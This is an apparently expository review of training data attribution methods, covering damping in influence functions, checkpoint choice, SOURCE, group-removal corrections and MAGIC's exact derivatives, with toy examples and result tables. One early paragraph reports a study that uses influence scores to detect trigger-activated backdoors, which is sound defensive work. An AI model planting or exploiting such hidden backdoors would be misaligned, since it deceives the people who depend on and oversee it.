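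According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Bayesian influence functions match the best classical influence functions and scale better with model size. They are most useful for a few targeted questions, because they avoid the large initial computation that methods such as EK-FAC need. Someone with many questions about one model can spread that computation over all of them.

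Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the scores to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input activates. They argue that a backdoor which leaves normal predictions intact must rely on directions that are flat for normal data, the directions that the covariance weights most. Their detector outperformed earlier ones on image models. This also suggests that flat directions can carry meaningful information, although detecting a backdoor is a different task from predicting the effect of removing data.

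### Is damping a repair or part of the question?

On one reading, damping is a numerical fix for a Hessian that cannot safely be inverted. The undamped estimate would then be the real target, and anyone with a good enough solver should use as little damping as possible.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) of Bae and colleagues includes damping in the definition of the quantity being estimated, so estimates with damping of 0.01 and 0.1 have different targets, and neither is wrong because it differs from the other. The SOURCE rule goes further by defining the target in terms of the training run, so that the damping constant represents how far training could have moved the parameters.

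The view that damping is a repair is convincing for negative eigenvalues. The answer should not depend on whether λ is slightly above or below 0.02, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian removes that problem without any damping. The view is less convincing for nearly flat directions, where damping determines how far the model would move, a distance that depends on how long it trains. The peak that Wang and colleagues found in the LDS also counts against this view, since accuracy should not fall at low damping if the undamped estimate is the target. But some of their calculations used approximate solvers, which work worst at low damping, and noise in the measured curvature could also produce a peak.

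Comparing estimates with the PBRF cannot settle the matter, because the PBRF itself changes with the damping constant. The estimates need a reference that stays fixed as the damping varies, such as retraining averaged over many seeds. A suitable experiment would compare them with that reference on a perceptron with a few thousand parameters, for which the Gauss-Newton Hessian can be inverted exactly. The experimenters would train it for 5, 20 and 80 epochs at the same learning rate, retrain for the same number of epochs each time, and find the damping constant with the highest LDS for each training length.

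If damping only corrects numerical errors in the inversion, exact inversion should remove the peak in the LDS, which should level off as damping approaches zero. If damping stands for the length of training, the best damping value should fall by a factor of about four each time training is made four times longer. If it mainly suppresses noise in the gradients and curvature, the best value should depend little on the length of training and should fall when the scores are averaged over more models.

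## Which checkpoint to use when training has not converged

If the damping constant represents the length of a training run, the choice of checkpoint also matters. Researchers usually compute influence at the last checkpoint, which in a neural network is rarely a minimum of the training loss.

### What a leftover gradient does

The classical derivation assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters. If the gradient at the checkpoint θˢ is a nonzero value g₀, then θˢ does not minimise the loss even with every example at its normal weight. No curve of minima passes through θˢ, so the influence formula no longer gives the tangent to the response function.

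A quadratic approximation to the loss around θˢ shows what the formula leaves out. If we remove z and move to the minimum of this approximation, ignoring the small change in curvature, the parameters change by

−H⁻¹g₀ + (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ)

The first term is the effect of finishing the training, the second is the influence estimate, and retraining measures their sum. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, so a leftover gradient only a millionth the size of z's gradient has about as much effect as removing z.

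Koh and Liang argued that the first term does no harm when we compare training examples, because it is the same for all of them. If it is the same, this holds for a single test example, since adding the same number to every measured change doesn't change the correlation. But if the retraining runs see different batches, each run drifts by a different amount. Further training can also move the model to a point where the test loss has a different slope, so removing z has a different effect than it would have had at θˢ.

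The PBRF avoids the problem, because θˢ already minimises its Bregman term, but it does not predict what retraining would produce.

### The ImageNet test

Basu and colleagues ran into this problem when testing influence estimates on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50, with about 25.5 million parameters, to a top-5 accuracy of 92.302%, the share of images for which the correct class was among the model's five best guesses. They then picked two test images at random, a kit fox with a loss of 2.634 and a gila monster with a loss of 0.081.

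For each test image, they computed the influence of every training image and took the 50 with the highest scores. Some of these made sense, such as the red wolves and dingoes on the kit fox's list, but that list also included an African elephant. They removed the 50 images one at a time and continued training for two epochs, about 5% of the original training time. For both test images, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the estimates and the measured changes were below 0.15.

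Basu and colleagues suspected that the model had not converged, so they also trained it for two more epochs on the full dataset. Accuracy barely changed, rising to 92.336%, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The first image must be the kit fox, because the gila monster's loss was too small to fall that far. The kit fox's loss therefore fell by about a quarter even though no training examples had been removed. The gila monster's loss nearly doubled, although Basu and colleagues describe the increase as slight.

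This control run shows that further training alone changes the test loss a lot, probably much more than one image in 1.2 million could. For this drift to explain the low correlations, it must also have varied from run to run, because a drift common to all 50 retraining runs would cancel out. Basu and colleagues saw high variability among the retraining results, but a single control run cannot measure how much of it comes from unfinished training. Repeating the control with several batch orders would have measured this.

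They also measured the size of the gradient, which was 20.18 for their model and 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. This is weak evidence about convergence because they measured the gradient's size on each batch of 128 images and then averaged the sizes, and that average stays above zero even at an exact minimum. For example, in the model that fits a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the gradients of the four losses at the best θ are 6, 4, 2 and −12, which sum to zero but have an average size of 6.

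### Training for longer

The obvious remedy is to keep training until the leftover gradient is negligible. Bae and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of training time by training a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on a tenth of MNIST for between 100 and 9,000 epochs. The non-convergence gap shrank as the number of epochs rose, even though each comparison run lasted half as long as the original training, which gave the longest-trained networks the most further training.

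Longer training is not always an option. Bae and colleagues stopped training their two-layer transformer early to prevent overfitting, even though this made the non-convergence gap the model's largest source of mismatch. Training to convergence would have produced a worse language model, and the influence scores would have applied to that worse model.

Influence estimates approach zero for examples that a network fits almost perfectly, as Zhang and Zhang found in very wide networks. At a very late checkpoint, the formula may therefore miss the examples the network has learned best, while at an early one the leftover gradient is large.

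### Following an example through the run

Unrolled differentiation does not need a minimum. It estimates what the same training run, stopped at the same moment, would have produced without z.

The model of the mean shows the difference. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step covers half the remaining distance to 4. We start at θ = 0 and stop after two steps, which take θ to 2 and then to 3. We then repeat the two steps without one of the numbers, keeping the weight on the others at 1/4. The table compares the actual change in the final θ with four estimates.

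| Removed | Actual change | Influence estimate at θ = 3 | Adding up the steps | SOURCE | Unrolled differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | +0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| 2 | −0.16 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| 10 | −1.78 | −1.75 | −2.25 | −1.42 | −1.63 |

The influence estimate for the 1 is ten times too large, and the estimate for the 2 has the wrong sign. The 1 pulled θ up in the first step, when θ was 0, and down in the second, when θ was 2, so its two pulls almost cancelled. The formula uses only the last checkpoint, where θ is above 1, so it predicts that removing the 1 would raise θ substantially.

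TracIn adds up the direct effect of z on each step. This overstates the effect of the 10 because it doesn't account for the second step partly undoing the first.

Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step, which takes a lot of memory in a large network. In 2024, the largest model anyone was known to have applied it to had about 300,000 parameters, but Ilyas and Engstrom have since applied it to one with two billion.

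### How SOURCE uses several checkpoints

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE as a substitute that needs only a handful of checkpoints. It works as follows:

1. Save a few checkpoints during training and group them into segments. Most of the experiments used six checkpoints in three segments, covering the early, middle and late parts of the run.
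2. Within each segment, average the gradient of the loss on z, the curvature and the learning rate, and treat these averages as constant.
3. Calculate how much z moved the parameters during that segment.
4. Reduce this movement by the amount that the later segments would have undone.
5. Add up the results for all the segments and multiply by the slope of the test measurement at the final parameters.

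Along a direction with average curvature h and average gradient g, a segment of K steps with learning rate η contributes

(g/N) × (1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h

to the change in the parameters after removing z. Each later segment then multiplies this contribution by its own value of e^(−ηKh). Both expressions come from applying the recurrence for unrolled differentiation K times with constant h and g, and replacing (1 − ηh)ᴷ with an exponential. The SOURCE column in the table uses one segment and the gradients at θ = 0 and θ = 2.

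In a steep direction or a long segment, the exponential is close to zero and the contribution is approximately g/(Nh), which is the influence formula. In a flat direction or a short segment, the contribution is approximately ηKg/N, which is the TracIn sum. A single checkpoint with an inverse Hessian is therefore the right approximation for directions in which training has nearly converged, and a plain sum of gradients is right for directions in which it has barely started.

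Later training erases early movements along steep directions of the loss, so only checkpoints from the last part of the run matter there. Along flat directions it erases almost nothing, so an example's effect early in training lasts to the end, and early checkpoints matter too.

The derivation of SOURCE assumes that gradients and curvature vary independently from one step to the next, which is not strictly true because each step starts where the previous one ended. SOURCE also averages over the random order of the batches, so it doesn't require a record of when each example was used in training.

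### SOURCE compared with influence functions

The SOURCE paper tests networks near convergence and networks whose training stopped early. Near convergence, the clearest figures come from a perceptron trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST. The table gives the LDS for subsets containing half the training data, both with scores from one trained model and with scores averaged over ten.

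| Method | Checkpoints used | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Last | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | Six | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | Every step | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SOURCE, averaging the parameters in each segment | Six | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | Six | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra is a version of unrolled differentiation that sets the curvature to zero. It used every training step but did worse than influence functions at a single checkpoint, so using more checkpoints is not enough without curvature. SOURCE uses both multiple checkpoints and curvature, and its advantage over influence functions is larger with one model than with ten.

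To test unconverged training, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the targets in Concrete and FashionMNIST and trained for only three epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on both datasets, the reverse of the order in the table. SOURCE did best, and its scores from a single model typically beat the other methods' averages over ten models. The paper presents these LDS results as bar charts without the numbers.

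Linear models have a single minimum, so they can be used to isolate the effect of stopping training early. After three epochs of linear regression on Concrete and logistic regression on a diabetes dataset, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions at every subset size. The difference narrowed with more epochs, and influence functions had high scores when the researchers solved for the exact minimum. Influence functions can therefore lose accuracy just because training stopped early, even in the models for which they work best.

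An important weakness of these comparisons is that their influence functions were almost undamped, with a damping constant of 10⁻⁸. The unconverged FashionMNIST run took about 280 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, which momentum raised to an effective rate of about 0.1 by carrying part of each step over into the next. The effective rate times the number of steps, ηK, is then about 28, which corresponds to damping of about 0.035. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, the influence functions multiplied the gradient by about 1,000, whereas SOURCE with one segment would multiply it by about 28.

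Some of SOURCE's advantage may come from better damping rather than from the extra checkpoints. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that influence functions are sensitive to the damping constant. The ASTRA experiments in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* got good scores using only the final parameters, with damping set by the SOURCE rule.

There is some evidence that the extra checkpoints also help. SOURCE usually had a higher LDS with three segments than with one, even though the one-segment version already includes damping that matches the length of the run.

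### Models trained in stages

The last checkpoint is least suitable when a model trains on one dataset and then on another, such as when developers pre-train a language model and then fine-tune it. The final parameters may be nearly optimal for the second dataset but far from optimal for the first, which the model may have partly forgotten.

The SOURCE paper tested this with RotatedMNIST, a dataset of digits rotated to five different angles. A perceptron trained for 20 epochs on four of the angles, then for 10 on the fifth, 30 degrees. The researchers asked how the first-stage images had affected the final model's outputs on test digits at 30 degrees. They ran a similar test with a ResNet-50 trained first on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings.

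Influence functions cannot represent the two stages, so the researchers computed them as if the model had trained on all the data at once, which assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. SOURCE used one segment per stage, calculating how far a first-stage image had moved the parameters and then how much of that movement remained after the second stage. SOURCE performed strongly against the other methods on both tasks.

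### How rankings change during a run

The ranking of training examples can change between checkpoints even when every estimate is accurate. In the model of the mean, the estimated effect of removing a number is proportional to its distance from θ. At θ = 0, the four numbers in order of importance are 10, 3, 2 and 1. At θ = 4, the last three reverse, and the order is 10, 1, 2 and 3.

In neural networks, an example's influence can also change during training because its gradient shrinks as the network learns it and because the curvature changes. This may be why *Dynamic Influence Tracker* found only a weak correlation between early and later influence.

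For language models, the evidence is mostly about how long an example's effect lasts. The effect of the injected example in *Learned, Then Lost* had disappeared by the end of pre-training. Averaging its influence scores from an early and a late checkpoint would give the wrong score for both, which is a reason to be wary of plain averages over checkpoints.

### The assumptions behind each choice

All the methods below assume that the final model responds linearly to a change in an example's weight, but they differ in their other assumptions about the training run.

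| Choice | What it assumes about training | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, little damping | Training reached a minimum | Final parameters |
| Last checkpoint, damping of 1/(ηK) | Gradients and curvature were similar throughout the run | Final parameters, learning rate and number of steps |
| Sum over checkpoints (TracIn) | Later steps neither undo nor amplify earlier effects | Several checkpoints and their learning rates |
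| Segments (SOURCE) | Gradients and curvature were roughly constant within each segment | Several checkpoints and details of the optimizer |
| Every step (exact unrolling) | Nothing further | A record of the whole run |

The last checkpoint is a reasonable choice for estimating how the finished model would respond to a small change, which is what the PBRF describes. It is also the only choice when a model's developers released only the final weights. Estimating what the model would have been like without certain data requires accounting for the training run, unless training came close to a minimum.

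With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions that use the same EK-FAC approximation. With three segments, the version that averages parameters takes three times as much as influence functions, and its single-model LDS was only 0.04 lower than SOURCE's in the FashionMNIST test.

The largest model in the SOURCE experiments was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is pre-training, which would make the averages within a segment unreliable. Using more segments would reduce this error but require more computation.

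## Removing one example or many

The SOURCE experiments tested influence estimates on models trained without half of the data, whereas Basu and colleagues removed one image at a time. Removing one example changes a model so little that random variation between training runs can hide the effect. The effect of removing a large group is clear, but the first-order approximation tends to be less accurate for such a large change.

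Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and the noise in one retraining run is ten times the spread of the true effects of single examples. If the effects in a group add up, the total effects of random groups of k examples vary about √k times as much as single effects do. The table gives the highest correlation to expect from perfect estimates with one run per group. In the model that fits a mean, the influence estimate always falls short of the true change by the fraction of the data removed, and the last column gives this error.

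| Examples removed | Expected correlation for perfect estimates | Shortfall of the estimate for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 50% |

Removing 100 random examples together improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as repeating a single removal 100 times, and it takes a hundredth of the training runs. But each run measures only the combined effect of the 100 examples.

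### Why summed estimates fall short

In the example of the mean, the estimated effects of removing the 3 (+0.25) and the 10 (−1.5) add up to −1.25, which would lower the mean from 4 to 2.75. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1 and 2, is actually 1.5, a change of −2.5, so the estimate is half the actual change.

As with a single removal, the estimate falls short because it divides by 2, the curvature of the loss on the full data. Removing two numbers halves the curvature to 1, and dividing by 1 gives the exact change, −2.5.

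This correction, which Sun and Valaee also use, is a Newton step. For a group S, it estimates the new parameters as

θ̂ + (1/N) H₋ₛ⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where the sum runs over the examples in S and H₋ₛ is the Hessian of the training loss without their terms. The formula is one step of Newton's method towards the minimum of the remaining loss. It is exact when the loss is quadratic, because Newton's method then reaches the minimum in one step.

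The shortfall can also put groups of different sizes in the wrong order. The influence estimates for removing the 3 and the 10 add up to a smaller drop in the mean than the estimate for removing the 10 alone (1.25 against 1.5), but the actual drop is larger (2.5 against 2). Removing the 3 raises the mean while the 10 is present, because the 3 is below the mean, but lowers it once the 10 is gone, because the 3 is then above the mean. Adding separate estimates cannot capture this change of sign.

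### Groups in linear models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence estimates for removing groups of examples from real datasets. They trained regularised logistic regression on five datasets with between 1,800 and 55,000 examples. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing many groups whose members should act together, such as examples with similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test example.

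The estimates still ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, even though many were far from the true size. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. A likely reason is that a convex loss curve lies above its tangent, so the tangent understates rises and overstates falls.

Naturally occurring groups gave similar results. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing all of one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

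Koh and colleagues split the error of the influence estimate into the error of the Newton step and the difference between the Newton step and the estimate. On most datasets the Newton step was very accurate, so the outdated Hessian caused most of the shortfall. If the group consists of copies of one example, the Newton step for a prediction equals the influence estimate multiplied by

1 / (1 − c)

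where c is the share of the curvature in the relevant direction that the copies provide. In the example of the mean, c is 1/2 and the factor is 2. For copies of an unusual example that provide 90% of the curvature in their direction, the estimate is ten times too small. For copies of a common example that provide 10%, the factor is only 1.1.

Rankings can therefore be wrong when c varies a lot between groups. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the correlation was low, and other data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. Their theory does not explain why the correlations on real data were so high, and they left open whether the pattern holds in neural networks.

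*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds the next term of the Taylor series to the estimate. In the example of the mean, the factor of 2 is the sum of the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, and the influence estimate keeps only the first term. Keeping two terms changes the estimated mean from 2.75 to about 2.13. The paper also divides the first-order term by the fraction of data that remains, which alone would make the first-order estimate exact in this model.

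The second-order correction requires the third derivative of the loss to be small. In a test with logistic regression on 10,000 artificial examples, second-order estimates correlated better with the results of retraining than first-order estimates did, across random groups of different sizes. This evidence is limited because the test used one misclassified test point and a convex model.

### When the Newton step is more accurate

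The Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, while the influence formula reuses one inverse for all groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out when the extra computation improves the estimate.

Earlier guarantees for the Newton step assumed that the loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Logistic regression meets this condition only with a penalty on large weights, and the error bound grows with the inverse cube of the penalty. Typical penalties are so small that the bound does not shrink as the dataset grows. Rubinstein and Hopkins assume the minimum curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends, and also that the Hessian changes slowly along the step.

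They then applied the theorem to logistic regression with p parameters and N examples whose features follow a normal distribution. When k examples are removed at random, and k and p are both much smaller than √N, the typical errors in the parameters are, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

- kp/N² for the Newton step
- (k^1.5 p^0.5 + k^0.5 p^1.5)/N² for the difference between the influence estimate and the Newton step

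In this model, the true change has a size of about √(kp)/N. The error relative to that change is about √(kp)/N for the Newton step and (k + p)/N for the influence estimate. These errors are similar when k and p are similar, but the Newton step is much more accurate when either k or p is far larger than the other. With p = 500 and k = 5, for example, the influence estimate's error is about ten times as large.

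The k/N term is the shortfall from the example of the mean, where removing more data removes more of the curvature. The p/N term arises because, in a model with many parameters, a single example can supply a noticeable share of the curvature in its own direction. Both errors are tiny under the theorem's conditions, but Rubinstein and Hopkins expect them to scale similarly for larger groups and models.

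For the worst possible group of each size, the Newton step is still more accurate when p is much larger than k. When k is larger than p, the two methods have errors of the same order.

A cheaper alternative, rescaled influence functions, adds up the Newton steps for removing each example alone. For worst-case groups, this is almost as accurate as the full Newton step. For large random groups, it needs a further factor of N/(N − k) to make up for the curvature that the whole group takes away. Rubinstein and Hopkins call the result doubly rescaled influence functions. In the example of the mean, the methods compare as follows:

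| Method | Estimated mean without 3 and 10 |
|---|---|
| Influence estimates, summed | 2.75 |
| Rescaled influence functions | 2.33 |
| Doubly rescaled influence functions | 0.67 |
| Newton step | 1.50 |
| Retraining | 1.50 |

The doubly rescaled estimate overshoots here because each single-example Newton step already contains a factor of 4/3, which the second rescaling counts again. With thousands of examples, this factor is almost exactly 1. On 65,536 artificial examples with 512 features, and on film reviews represented by BERT features, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially for larger random groups.

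These results are for convex losses. With a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the loss on the remaining examples has a local minimum near the end of the Newton step, and retraining may end somewhere else.

### Groups in deep networks

Bae and colleagues (2022) varied how much of the training data they removed for a perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST. The linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples, which they attribute to the PBRF becoming more nonlinear. The warm-start gap also grew. Removing a large group therefore makes influence estimates a worse approximation of the PBRF, and the PBRF a worse substitute for retraining from scratch.

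This result, like those of their experiments on width, is hard to interpret because they measured a distance between outputs. That distance grows with the size of the true change even if the relative error does not.

Choi and colleagues' measurements avoid this problem. They report the Spearman correlation and R², which is 1 when the predicted changes equal the reference changes and falls when the predicted sizes are wrong. The table gives medians over the test examples, with the PBRF as the reference. The last column is for their estimator, which splits each group into two clusters by gradient and gives each cluster its own weight to account for some of the lost curvature.

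| Model and data | Removed | Spearman, summed influence | R², summed influence | R², two weighted clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dog and fish images | 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.985 |
| Logistic regression, dog and fish images | 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 1% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.995 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 30% | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.968 |
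| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.975 |

As in linear models, the summed estimates rank the groups almost perfectly, but their magnitudes become less accurate as the groups grow. Most of the error again comes from ignoring how removing a group changes the curvature. A damped Newton step with the Gauss-Newton Hessian of the remaining examples raised R² to 0.990 for the logistic regression with 30% of the examples removed, and to 0.999 for the perceptron with 10% removed.

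ResNet9 had a low R² even though only 1% of the images were removed. Estimates that were all 1% too small would still have given an R² above 0.99. The R² may be low because a few images provide much of the curvature in some directions of a large network, so removing them has a disproportionate effect. Choi and colleagues did not compute the full Newton step for ResNet9, which would have tested this.

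### What a good LDS shows about single examples

The LDS measures only how well the predictions are ordered, not their size. In the example of the mean, influence estimates correctly rank all six ways of keeping two numbers, so their LDS is 1, although every estimated change is half the true one.

A good LDS is still some evidence about single examples. If the effects of examples add up exactly and averaging over seeds has removed the noise, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual examples. Summing effects over a subset does not make poor scores look better, because the true effects partly cancel along with the errors.

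However, the examples with the largest effects dominate this correlation. Suppose 1% of the training examples have effects ten times as large as the rest. A method that scored those correctly and gave every other example zero would have a correlation of about 0.7. That is higher than the LDS of many influence methods, yet the method would give no information about the other 99% of the examples.

Experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. They split one group of 6,000 MNIST images into clusters of 5,997 and 3. Across 100 such groups, ignoring the smaller cluster lowered the median Spearman correlation of the summed estimates from 0.997 to 0.794, and R² from 0.978 to 0.630.

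The LDS also measures a different effect from leave-one-out retraining, which gives redundant examples almost no influence. Suppose a model gets a test question right exactly when it has seen at least one of two identical examples. Removing either copy alone from the full dataset has no effect. But in a random half of the data, one copy is missing about half the time, so including the other raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. A method that correctly predicted the leave-one-out effect would therefore do badly on the LDS.

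A low LDS is also ambiguous, because even correct estimates of each example's effect can give a low score when the effects are not additive. Whether this happens depends on how much data the evaluators remove. Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet when removing 1% of the data, whereas ASTRA's 0.6 for ResNet-9 comes from removing half, so the gap is partly due to a harder test.

The models trained for an LDS cannot be used to check the score of a typical example. If each model is trained on a random half of the data, any given example is in the training set of about half the models, and comparing these with the rest gives an estimate of the example's average effect. But the other training examples also vary from model to model. If effects add up, this variation gives the estimate an error of about √(N/m) times the typical effect of a single example, where N is the number of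 training examples and m is the number of models. With 50,000 examples and 500 models, the error is ten times the typical effect, so the comparison can detect only examples with unusually large effects.

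## What exact derivatives and fixed random seeds show

Influence estimates can disagree with retraining because the estimates are wrong or because random choices in training change the result, and most tests don't show which. Ilyas and Engstrom addressed both problems by computing the derivative exactly and fixing every random choice. Their method, MAGIC, predicted the effect of removing data almost perfectly in networks where standard influence estimates did badly.

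### Fixing the random choices

Let w be a list of weights, one per training example, where 1 is the normal weight and 0 means the example is missing. Let f(w) be the final model's loss on a test example. If the initialisation or batch order varies between runs, f(w) is random, and the expected squared error of any prediction p has two parts:

(p − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)]

The second part does not depend on p, so no method can reduce it, but it becomes zero if every run starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches. To remove an example, the researcher sets its weight to zero wherever it would have appeared and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. Hardware can still cause tiny differences between identical runs, but Deng and colleagues found this error to be small compared with the total.

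Fixing the random choices also changes what a method predicts. Most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if certain data were left out. MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have behaved if the same training run had left out those data, a task Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model data attribution.

### Differentiating backwards through training

Unrolled differentiation can follow one training example forwards through the run, but repeating that for 50,000 examples takes far too much computation. MAGIC works backwards from the loss on one test example and gets the derivative for every training example in a single pass:

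1. Train the model, recording the random choices and saving some of the intermediate states.
2. Compute the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters. This is the sensitivity of the loss to the final state.
3. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, calculate how a little more weight would have changed the update, multiply by the sensitivity and add the result to the example's score.
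4. Convert the sensitivity so that it refers to the state before that step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until reaching the start of training.

In the earlier two-step run from the example of the mean, θ went from 0 to 2 and then to 3. We measure θ itself, so the final sensitivity is 1. Each step halves any existing difference in θ, so the sensitivity before the second step is 0.5. At each step, each number's contribution moves θ an eighth of the way towards that number.

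| Number | Second step (θ = 2, sensitivity 1) | First step (θ = 0, sensitivity 0.5) | Predicted change if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.063 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.188 | −0.31 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.625 | −1.63 | −1.78 |

The derivative is exact, so the remaining errors come only from using a tangent to predict the removal of a quarter of the data.

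The backward pass needs the state before every step, including anything the optimizer carries over from earlier steps. Storing every state would take too much memory for a large model, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning short stretches of training. In practice, a backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

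MAGIC needs a separate pass for each test example, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of test images, while that of the influence-based methods EK-FAC and TRAK hardly grows. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times longer. MAGIC therefore loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 images.

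### How well the derivative predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. For Gemma, they trained only a small set of added parameters. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. On Gemma-2B it was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the other two methods' predictions were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same axes. MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the tangent is less accurate further from the full dataset.

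Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 300 retrained models per setting in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Their test covers more test examples and several seeds, but it is not an independent replication because Ilyas is an author of both papers. The table gives MAGIC's average LDS over ten seeds for the ResNet-9 and four for the language model.

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
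|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The derivative loses accuracy between 1% and 5% for the network trained from scratch but not for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on a small dataset probably changes the model so little that its response stays nearly linear.

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of backward passes. One pass can differentiate any weighted sum of test losses, so it is enough for the average loss on a whole test set. To get separate scores for 500 test images, they ran fewer passes on chosen combinations of the losses and reconstructed the rest. With 1% of the data removed, 50 passes gave an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 100 passes gave 0.45, about half of what 500 separate passes achieved. The derivatives for different test images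 apparently have too little in common for a few passes to replace all 500.

### What the gap says about influence estimates

MAGIC and the influence formula both give each training example one score and add the scores up. Ilyas and Engstrom tested them against the same retrained models, with no randomness in the training. The gap between MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 and the influence formula's 0.25 must therefore come from the scores themselves, not from the linear approximation or noise in the benchmark. An influence estimate uses gradients and curvature from the end of training as though the model had reached a minimum, and EK-FAC also approximates the curvature. MAGIC's exact derivative needs neither that assumption nor that approximation.

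The result also shows that retraining can cleanly measure the effect of removing a small amount of data. When the exact derivative predicts this effect accurately and the influence estimate does not, the error comes from the estimate's approximation to the derivative.

The comparison puts the older methods at a greater disadvantage than it appears to, though, because they use little or no information about this run's data order. Suppose an example's effect is the sum of an average effect and a deviation specific to the run, and the effects in two runs have a correlation of 0.05. A perfect estimate of the average effects would then have a correlation of only √0.05, or about 0.22, with the effects in either run, and its LDS on a test with fixed seeds would be about the same.

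Correlations between runs can be this low in language models. If they are also this low in the CIFAR-10 network, much of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 comes from the difference between one run and the average run, and only the rest is inaccuracy. Inaccuracy still seems to contribute, since better solvers raised the LDS of influence functions even when the reference was an average over seeds.

### A model that learns arithmetic

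Lee and colleagues tested the same derivative on language models as they learned a skill. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples showing every intermediate result, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and code. The training data included single operations and some two-step chains, such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The larger model solved all 200 test problems of this withheld kind, and control models trained without arithmetic solved none.

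Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model from the period when it learned the skill. From each, they trained for 100 more steps on new text and used MAGIC to predict the effect of leaving out 1% of that text. They checked the predictions against 48 retraining runs for each of eight test queries. The last column gives the median standard deviation of the measured changes in loss.

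| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Typical change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.00027 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.00023 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.00008 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.000006 |

Ordinary variation between seeds would almost certainly hide changes as small as those in the last row, but with the random choices fixed, the derivative still ranked the removals almost perfectly. The result was weakest when the skill was just appearing, but this may be chance, because all four checkpoints came from a single parent run.

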